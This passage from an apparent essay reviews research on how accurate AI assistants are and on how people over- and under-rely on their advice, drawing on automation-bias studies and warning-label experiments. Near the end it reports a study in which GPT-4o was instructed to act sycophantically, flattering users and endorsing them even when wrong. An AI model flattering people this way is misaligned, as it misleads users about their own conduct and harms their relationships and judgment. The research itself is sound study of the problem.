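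The largest gap is that students don't know p. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey wanted to know it, and one asked, "What categories are more reliable?" Published tests give a partial answer.

### How reliable assistants are, task by task

The best models in late 2026 are very accurate on easy questions but not perfectly consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The same five averaged 86% when a family counted as correct only if the model answered all four variants correctly on four tries each, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

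If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six of its recorded tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking an assistant the same question twice can expose errors on questions it sometimes gets right, but it would only repeat its errors on questions it always fails.

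A different assistant isn't a fully independent check either, because models often fail on the same version of a question. In families of question variants that at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failed tries on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

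Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well these models answer easy questions in general. One person, working with only pen and paper, correctly answered 91% of the original questions (one per family). By the rule p > q, that person would have scored higher by copying one of the five best models.

The test's categories aren't school subjects, but arithmetic, sorting and logical deduction all come up in schoolwork. On questions without pictures, the nine best models got all sixteen answers right in 83% to 97% of families. The models' strengths were nearly the reverse of people's. Logical deduction was hardest for people but almost always easy for the models. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the hardest tasks for the models. So how hard a question feels to a student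 is a poor guide to whether the assistant will get it right.

#### Everyday questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a ten-week test in which staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but the chatbots were weaker on facts that had recently changed and on rules that differ between the four nations of the UK, which they sometimes presented as applying everywhere. A student could therefore check anything that changes over time or depends on where they live.

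The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models on questions about British public services and also found them inconsistent. Chatbots can also miss mistakes in the question. In *Can you trust AI?*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for tax-free savings. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT gave advice without pointing this out. In a separate test of money questions, Which? found that chatbots did better on simple queries whose answers are easy to find online.

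#### News

The broadest test of chatbots' answers about news, reported in the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is now more than a year old. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, judged more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 31% had serious sourcing problems. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

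The often-repeated 45% figure can include answers that are true but badly sourced, so it isn't an error rate. About 20% of answers had major accuracy issues, which is the more relevant figure for a student copying a fact. The EBU and BBC reported improvements since an earlier BBC study. They don't appear to have run a later round.

A smaller test from August 2026 was more favourable to chatbots. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They put 30 of these questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines.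 The AI summaries above search results did worse. People who check a chatbot's answers often use a search engine, but on these questions the search engines were more likely than the chatbots to repeat the falsehood.

That same month, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, in some cases after its fact-checkers had published corrections. Both tests used falsehoods the testers had chosen, so neither shows how often an assistant is wrong about an ordinary news story.

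#### References

Assistants are still bad at supplying references from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the five models first released in 2026 invented the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. Two of the 26 models often declined to answer, which is better than inventing a paper but leaves the student without a reference.

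Newer models can invent more references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that several open-weight models from 2026, tested without internet access, cited far more works than their 2025 predecessors, so each response contained more invented references. The paper suggests that training with search tools taught the models to cite sources routinely, and that they still do so without the tools. Longer reasoning helps somewhat. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that when the model was asked for 20 references per paper without search, more of them could be verified at the higher reasoning setting.

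Web search helps more but doesn't solve the problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links supplied by ten systems from 2025 that could search the web. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links had apparently never existed, and 5% to 18% didn't open. The failure rate also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4% of links in mathematics didn't open, compared with 17% in healthcare and medicine.

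"Always verify" is clearly the right rule for a chatbot's references, because they are often wrong and clicking a link or searching for a title takes seconds. This only shows that the source exists. Finding out whether it supports the claim means reading it, which takes much longer.

#### Pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded. This is partly because 58% of the test's questions included a picture, but the models were also less consistent on those questions. They most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, so it would look plausible to anyone who didn't check.

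More reasoning time hardly helps with vision tasks. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned longer, the share of vision families it answered perfectly rose only from 67% to 70%, while the share for mathematical and rule-following families rose from 55% to 98%. But people are good at vision tasks. A student can recount the cells in a biology diagram in a few seconds and will probably catch a chatbot's mistake.

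### Why one accuracy figure cannot guide a student

The table applies the formula to some of these results, assuming low stakes (L = 1) and a perfect check (s = 1). The tests define errors differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Answer | Share wrong | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, five best models of 2026 | 2–4% | 0.04–0.09 |
| The same questions, two weakest small models | 25–31% | 0.50–0.63 |
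| News, four assistants in 2025 (major accuracy issues) | 20% | 0.40 |
| Links, ten systems with web search from 2025 (never existed) | 3–13% | 0.06–0.27 |
| Biomedical references, five models of 2026 (invented) | 35% | 0.71 |

If a right answer is worth ten minutes of a student's time, a check is worth less than a minute in the first row and about seven minutes in the last. The first two rows cover the same questions with different models, so a student who doesn't know which model an app uses could misjudge the value of a check by a factor of ten.

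Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. Suppose a student asks an assistant for 90 explanations, of which 98% are right, and 10 references, of which 65% are right. The assistant's overall accuracy is 94.7%. With L = 1 and s = 1, a student who knows only this figure will value each check at 0.106. If each check costs 0.08, the student will check all 100 answers, gaining 10.6 from repaired errors at a cost of 8, for a net gain of 2.6. A student who checks only the references gains 7 at a cost of 0.8, for a net gain of 6.2.

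If each check takes 0.15 units of effort, the student who knows only the average will check nothing and hand in three or four bad references. The average is accurate in both cases, but relying on it leads the student to check too little in this case and too much in the other.

### Separating two kinds of misjudgment

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition judges decisions by their outcomes. If an assistant is right 95% of the time on some kind of question and a student 60% of the time, the student should follow it every time, but 5% of those decisions would count as over-reliance. In many experiments, people score lower than the AI would alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, yet under the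 usual definition most of their losses count as over-reliance.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an alternative that compares people's answers before and after they see the advice. One of its measures is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice. This method takes the student's own answer into account, but it still judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be correct.

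Guo and colleagues look only at cases in which the person and the AI disagree. They define the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the person follows the AI. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each side is to be right. The difference has two parts:

- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. It is the gap between the ideal decision-maker's best score and the best score possible at the person's own reliance level.
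- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. It is the gap between the best score possible at that reliance level and the person's actual score.

In an invented example, a student and an assistant disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right each time. The assistant is right 90% of the time on the 50 mathematics questions and 30% of the time on the 50 questions about pictures. The student does best by following the assistant on all of the mathematics questions and none of the picture questions, for an expected score of 80.

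| Student | Times assistant followed | Score | Best score at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts it on everything | 20 | 44 | 56 | 24 | 12 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 50 | 50 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Always follows it | 100 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows it on mathematics only | 50 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues divide these losses, counted here in questions, by the most that combining the two sets of answers could add. In this example that maximum is 20, the difference between the ideal score and the score from always following the assistant. Measuring losses by score also gives trivial misjudgments little weight, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal sources lowers the score only slightly.

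The method requires students to write down their own answers before they see the assistant's, which is easy in an experiment but unusual in homework. It also doesn't let students check the answers, only choose between the two. It still clarifies what different lessons could achieve. A student who learns only that the assistant is right in 60% of disagreements should always follow it, and will score 60. To score 80, the student must also know that the assistant is good at mathematics and bad at pictures.

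## How often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones

Teaching distrust helps students who accept too many wrong answers but harms students who already reject right ones. Researchers have studied the first mistake for longer, beginning with pilots.

### History: automation bias in the cockpit

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied how people work alongside computers that monitor an aircraft. Their paper *Automation Bias* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. An error of omission is missing a problem because the computer didn't flag it, as when a student has an assistant proofread an essay and overlooks a misspelling the assistant missed. An error of commission is following a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a student copies an assistant's wrong date for a battle even though the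 right one is in a textbook open in front of them.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. The students tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever something needed a response. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a false instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the false instructions, although a look at the gauges or map would have shown that they were wrong.

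Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) concluded in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that the students without the aid did better at monitoring. That is true of the events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for the others, according to the totals in the NASA report. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost them about 6 where it was wrong. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving their total once it failed on about 20% of events.

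On average, the aided students estimated the aid's reliability at 81% to 82%, when it was 94% both for noticing events and for giving correct instructions. They still followed most of its false instructions, so people who underestimate a machine's reliability won't necessarily check it.

In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. Those told that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six false ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be chance, even though a check took only a glance. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference either. A third group was told to verify and was also told that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make errors of omission and commission. This group followed 2.59 false instructions, reliably fewer than the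 other groups. None of the training reduced errors of omission.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

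### Experts who receive wrong advice

Medicine has since become the main field for this research. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

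| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

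Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, the gaps in the table combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Another experiment, a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals, also measured accuracy without AI advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, correct advice made the professionals much more accurate, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without any.

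In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system in Dratsch and colleagues' study erred far more often than systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. Their study shows that radiologists can be swayed by wrong advice, but it can't show how much accuracy they lose in ordinary screening.

Knowledge sometimes protects people more than it did in the mammogram study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. The exact figures are uncertain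 because each group made only 30 readings per condition, but more experienced readers were affected less, as in the mammogram study. Students asking about a new topic are more like the inexperienced readers.

Errors of omission appeared again in a 2026 study that Sánchez reviews. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time.

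People may accept some wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians read the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases. A student who copies a wrong answer from a chatbot might also copy it from a confident classmate, and a lesson about how chatbots work would help only with the chatbot.

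### Physicians trained in AI literacy

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. Unlike the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who had no special training in judging AI, these physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. It covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, which is far more than most school lessons offer.

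Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the advice unaltered and 22 to receive advice with deliberate errors on three of the six cases. Nobody had to read the advice, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know each participant's group scored the participants' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

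| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences are slightly larger than the raw ones. They are averages across all six cases, but the second group received sound advice in three of them. If both groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points per affected case.

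The trial therefore shows that people can complete a substantial AI literacy course and still follow bad advice. It doesn't show that the course was useless because, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. Qazi and colleagues randomised the errors, not the training, so their results measure only the effect of the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a change to how they received the advice.

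The trial also had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians who received flawed advice on three cases would have done better with none.

### When doctors gain little from a good assistant

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an accurate assistant. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

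A physician who copied GPT-4's answers would have outscored most colleagues, but this doesn't prove that the physicians saw good advice and rejected it. Goh and colleagues suggest that some may have prompted the model badly and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation.

An August 2026 article in Medical Economics says that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts. The article also reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to double-check its work lowered performance. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an imperfect check changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

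### Students' two kinds of mistake

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. The students who were least accurate at first gained the most.

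Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but couldn't reliably tell whether it had improved their answers. Every student heard the lecture, so the study can't show what the lecture contributed, a limitation it shares with the trial in Pakistan.

#### What goes with each mistake

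Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, looked for student traits associated with accepting wrong answers and with rejecting right ones. Fifty undergraduates in computing-related courses solved 14 Python programming problems. Each problem came with an AI chatbot's recommendation, which the researchers had written in advance. Eight recommendations were correct, and six contained an error such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of incorrect recommendations that students accepted, and under-reliance as the share of correct ones that they rejected.

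Students who rated their programming knowledge higher rejected fewer sound recommendations (r = −0.44, where r runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no linear relationship). So did students who were more confident in their programming (r = −0.31) and students who enjoyed thinking problems through more (r = −0.31). Among these students, nothing the researchers measured before the task, including self-rated knowledge, general trust in AI and worries about trusting it, significantly predicted over-reliance (accepting wrong recommendations).

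Students' self-rated AI literacy was unrelated to how often they accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. Pitts and colleagues measured it with four questions, including whether students understood the risks of AI assistants and could prompt them well. The researchers suspect that students may feel knowledgeable without being able to spot an unreliable answer. This result is weak evidence against AI literacy lessons, because the study didn't include any, but it is a reason not to judge a lesson by how literate students feel afterwards.

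Students who trusted the chatbot more after the task had followed more of its flawed recommendations (r = 0.44). Pitts and colleagues propose a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted answer raises trust and trust makes students less careful with the next one. A simpler explanation is that students who missed the errors had no reason to lower their opinion of the chatbot. The correlation fits both explanations because the researchers measured this trust only at the end.

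With 50 students, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.64. The researchers also tested ten factors against three outcomes, so one or two of the thirty correlations would probably look significant by chance. The link with trust is among the strongest, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

#### 315 quiz conversations

Pitts and colleagues decided how often the chatbot in their experiment erred. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) instead studied students using a real assistant on real quiz questions. In autumn 2023, they replaced the human tutors in study sessions at Johns Hopkins University with GPT-4 for half an hour. The 182 students who used it had 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health.

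For each conversation, Zheng and colleagues recorded whether GPT-4's answer was factually correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. Students gave a wrong final answer after ignoring correct, relevant advice in 46 conversations (14.6%) and after following wrong advice in 13 (4.1%). The researchers take this as a sign that the students didn't over-rely on AI.

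The label "inappropriate reliance" covers two situations. The first, following a wrong answer and failing, accounts for the 13 conversations. The second, following an answer that is correct but off the point and failing, happened once. A note to the results gives 46 for the second, but the categories add up to 315 only if the figure is 1.

Counting only failures also leaves out students who ignored good advice and solved the problem anyway, and those who followed bad advice but still got it right. The counts below include these students too.

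| GPT-4's answer | Followed | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 131 | 81 | 212 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 2 | 45 | 47 |
| Wrong | 30 | 26 | 56 |

Students were more likely to follow a wrong answer when they got one than to ignore a correct, relevant one. They followed 54% of the wrong answers (30 times) and ignored 38% of the correct, relevant ones (81 times). The second mistake was more common overall because students had nearly four times as many chances to make it.

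The students also followed correct, relevant answers (62%) only slightly more often than wrong ones (54%), a gap that could be due to chance. This gives a d′ of about 0.2, meaning they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model assigned most of the labels and its mistakes would make the gap look smaller, although it agreed with human coders more than 85% of the time on test cases. In 35 of the 81 cases where students ignored good advice, they still reached a right answer, and some of them may have known what to do without help.

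In 66 conversations, students followed correct, relevant advice and still got the problem wrong. This was a more common way to fail than either kind of misplaced reliance. In one example, GPT-4 gave the right formula for a change in entropy, which divides heat by temperature, but the student divided by 20, apparently the temperature in Celsius, instead of 293 kelvin. Knowing some physics would have helped this student, but being more suspicious of GPT-4 would not. The explanation printed under the example describes the student as not following the advice, which shows how hard it can be to distinguish ignoring an answer from misapplying it.

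These students had little experience with ChatGPT and had just lost the tutors they were used to, which may have made them unusually reluctant to rely on it. GPT-4 gave a factually wrong answer in 17.8% of the conversations. A current assistant would probably do much better on quiz problems, so students who behaved the same way would accept fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones.

### Why the balance depends on the assistant's error rate

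Let e be the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong, a the share of wrong answers that a student accepts, and r the share of right answers that the student rejects. Then

over-reliance = e × a

under-reliance = (1 − e) × r

where both are shares of all answers. The two are equal when e = r / (a + r). Above that error rate the student accepts wrong answers more often than they reject right ones, and below it the order reverses.

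Before any lesson, the student from the opening example accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The table shows the results over 1,000 answers from assistants of different quality.

| Share of answers wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Over-reliance as a share of both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
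| 2% | 12 | 98 | 11% |

The student's habits and d′ are the same in every row, but over-reliance looks like the main problem at the top of the table and a minor one at the bottom. The student accepts wrong answers as often as they reject right ones when the assistant is wrong about 14% of the time.

Most laboratory studies use high error rates. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases that one group saw, Pitts and colleagues in 43% of the problems, and Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the 40 test mammograms. If only one answer in fifty were wrong, a participant who judged 14 answers would usually see no errors, and the researchers couldn't observe how that person handles them. But anyone who assumes that everyday homework produces the same mix of mistakes as these studies will overestimate the share that comes from over-reliance.

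The mammogram study shows how much the share of wrong suggestions can matter. On average, an inexperienced radiologist misrated about 9.6 of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions and, at the rate in the table, about 5.7 of the 28 with right ones. If only 2 of the 40 suggestions had been wrong, the same rates would have produced 1.6 mistakes after wrong suggestions and 7.7 after right ones. Some misratings after wrong suggestions may not have copied them, but mistakes after right suggestions would still have gone from the less common kind to the more common.

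On the easy questions described earlier, the best models of 2026 are wrong 2% to 4% of the time on a single try. On similar homework questions, a student with ordinary habits would reject right answers more often than they would accept wrong ones. More than a third of the references an assistant supplies from memory may be invented, and for such references the same student would mostly err by accepting false ones.

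### What a defender of distrust can answer

Counting mistakes treats them as equally bad, but a defender of distrust could argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. In the 5% row, the accepted wrong answers do more total harm if each is more than about three times as harmful as a rejected right one. At an error rate of 2%, each has to be more than eight times as harmful. A wrong drug dose easily exceeds both thresholds. A false idea about fractions that a child carries into the next year might too, but a wrong answer to one quiz question probably doesn't.

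A defender can also cite Rowe's point that people check less when checking seldom turns up an error. If so, students would come to accept more than 60% of wrong answers. Skitka's experiment gives this some support, because students with an aid missed events that nearly everyone noticed without one. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task also made more errors of both kinds. But the experiment compared having an aid with having none, not a good aid with a better one. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read faster as their session went on, which could be due to falling vigilance or simply practice.

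The harm from falling vigilance is limited, however. If an assistant's error rate drops from 20% to 5%, a student who stops checking and believes everything will accept 50 wrong answers in 1,000, fewer than the 120 they accepted when they were more careful. They will also stop rejecting right ones. The student would be worse off overall only if the remaining errors were much more harmful than the earlier ones, for example because the student now trusts the assistant with medical questions as well as spelling.

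Falling vigilance is also a problem for the rule that students should check everything, because ordering the students Skitka studied to verify made no clear difference.

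## Whether warnings improve judgment or only raise doubt

Many assistants display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same under every answer, so it doesn't show students which answers are wrong. A general warning can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it prompts them to apply knowledge or effort they otherwise wouldn't. If it doesn't, it can only make them less willing to accept answers in general, or have no effect. A teacher who tells a class to distrust every answer is giving the same kind of warning, so experiments with notices are useful evidence about such lessons.

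In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising, but few studies have tested it. None of the reviewed studies compared error-prone content with safer content in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people who learn that references are unreliable would check them more closely than other content. The reviewers add that an organisation that posts a warning usually advertises its system too, which may remove the doubt the warning creates.

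### Notices beside a chatbot's answers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning. Some students saw the familiar warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and others did not. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how the students responded to ChatGPT's advice. It apparently neither improved their judgment nor made them more suspicious.

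Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. They recruited 400 Americans online and asked each to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, chosen at random from good and bad examples, and then answered again.

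A control group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw each piece of advice end with a reminder to verify it, since the model might lack the full context. A third group saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth group received an argument or calculation that led towards an answer without stating it.

The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. Their main measure, the appropriate reliance ratio, is the share of good advice people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed. The table shows the LSAT results and the d′ calculated from the two shares.

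| Group | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 |

All three measures reduced over-reliance, but only the disclaimer led to a statistically significant improvement in the ratio (p = .04). No group's final accuracy differed significantly from the control group's. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen the better of the two answers.

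The ratio can rise when students become more suspicious but no better at judging advice. In the opening example, the lesson that only raised the student's threshold lifts the ratio from 1.5 to 4 without changing d′. The disclaimer result on the LSAT is more convincing evidence of better judgment because people followed slightly more good advice as well as less bad advice, whereas a higher threshold alone would have reduced both.

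The disclaimer had less effect on the jar task. When following an estimate is defined as moving more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer cut the share of bad estimates that people followed from 61% to 53%, and the share of good ones from 80% to 74%. The implied d′ was 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it, so the disclaimer at most raised people's threshold for following advice. Under stricter and looser definitions d′ rose a little, but none of the three measures reliably improved the ratio on this task under any definition.

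The success on the LSAT may be luck, since it was the only clear improvement among twelve comparisons of the ratio, but a real effect is also plausible. Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could check advice only by going over the question again. That can expose a bad argument in a logic question, but it can't reveal beans hidden behind other beans in a photograph.

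Because the experiment mixed good and bad advice evenly, suspicion also did less harm than it would with a more accurate assistant. Suppose an assistant was right in 950 of 1,000 disagreements, and highlighting reduced the shares of good and bad advice people followed by as much as it did in the experiment. Highlighting would then keep people from following 9 bad answers and 133 good ones. In the experiment, people may have followed less good advice only by chance, but with an assistant this accurate, even a much smaller drop would outweigh the benefit.

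The disclaimer also had a good effect on confidence. Across all the groups, participants gained more confidence in their LSAT answers after misjudging the advice than after judging it correctly. But in the disclaimer group, those who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice. The researchers doubt that a fixed notice would keep working for long, because people learn to ignore repeated alarms.

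### Instructions to be skeptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether distrust helps people who receive wrong advice. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Some participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, while others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

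All participants read that the system performed well but could make errors. Those in the distrust group also read that some errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition could help with the rest. They were told to use the advice but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. A teacher might give students a similar warning about chatbots.

The instruction to distrust didn't help. The advice raised d′, a measure of how well people sorted the images, by 0.85 in the distrust group and 0.89 in the other group. Correct advice helped the distrust group slightly less, and this difference was fairly clear. Wrong advice harmed both groups about equally.

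The distrust group's answers matched 85.1% of the correct advice and 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% in the other group. These rates imply a d′ (a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong) of 1.19 for the distrust group and 1.17 for the other. In a summary by TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, Peters says the instruction had "hardly any impact on the use of advice".

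The results also differed across the four versions of the experiment. The distrust instruction seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory and to hinder those who sorted the same shapes online. Peters and Scharlau found no clear reason for the difference.

Participants noticed when the advice got worse. Their trust fell during the bad phase, though not noticeably when accuracy first dropped, from 90% to 75%. When the advice improved, their performance recovered but their trust did not. People who trusted the system more gained more from correct advice (r = 0.38) and lost more to wrong advice (r = −0.39), as one would expect if trust mostly sets the threshold for accepting advice.

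In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, Spearing and colleagues (2025) used a warning to try to discredit AI as a source before people encountered misinformation it had generated. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the misinformation's influence on their reasoning.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar pattern with personal advice. A sycophantic assistant flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they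 were wrong, or that such agreement had also been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11. People's belief that they were right fell by 0.08 to 0.09, which could be due to chance, and their willingness to repair the relationship barely changed.

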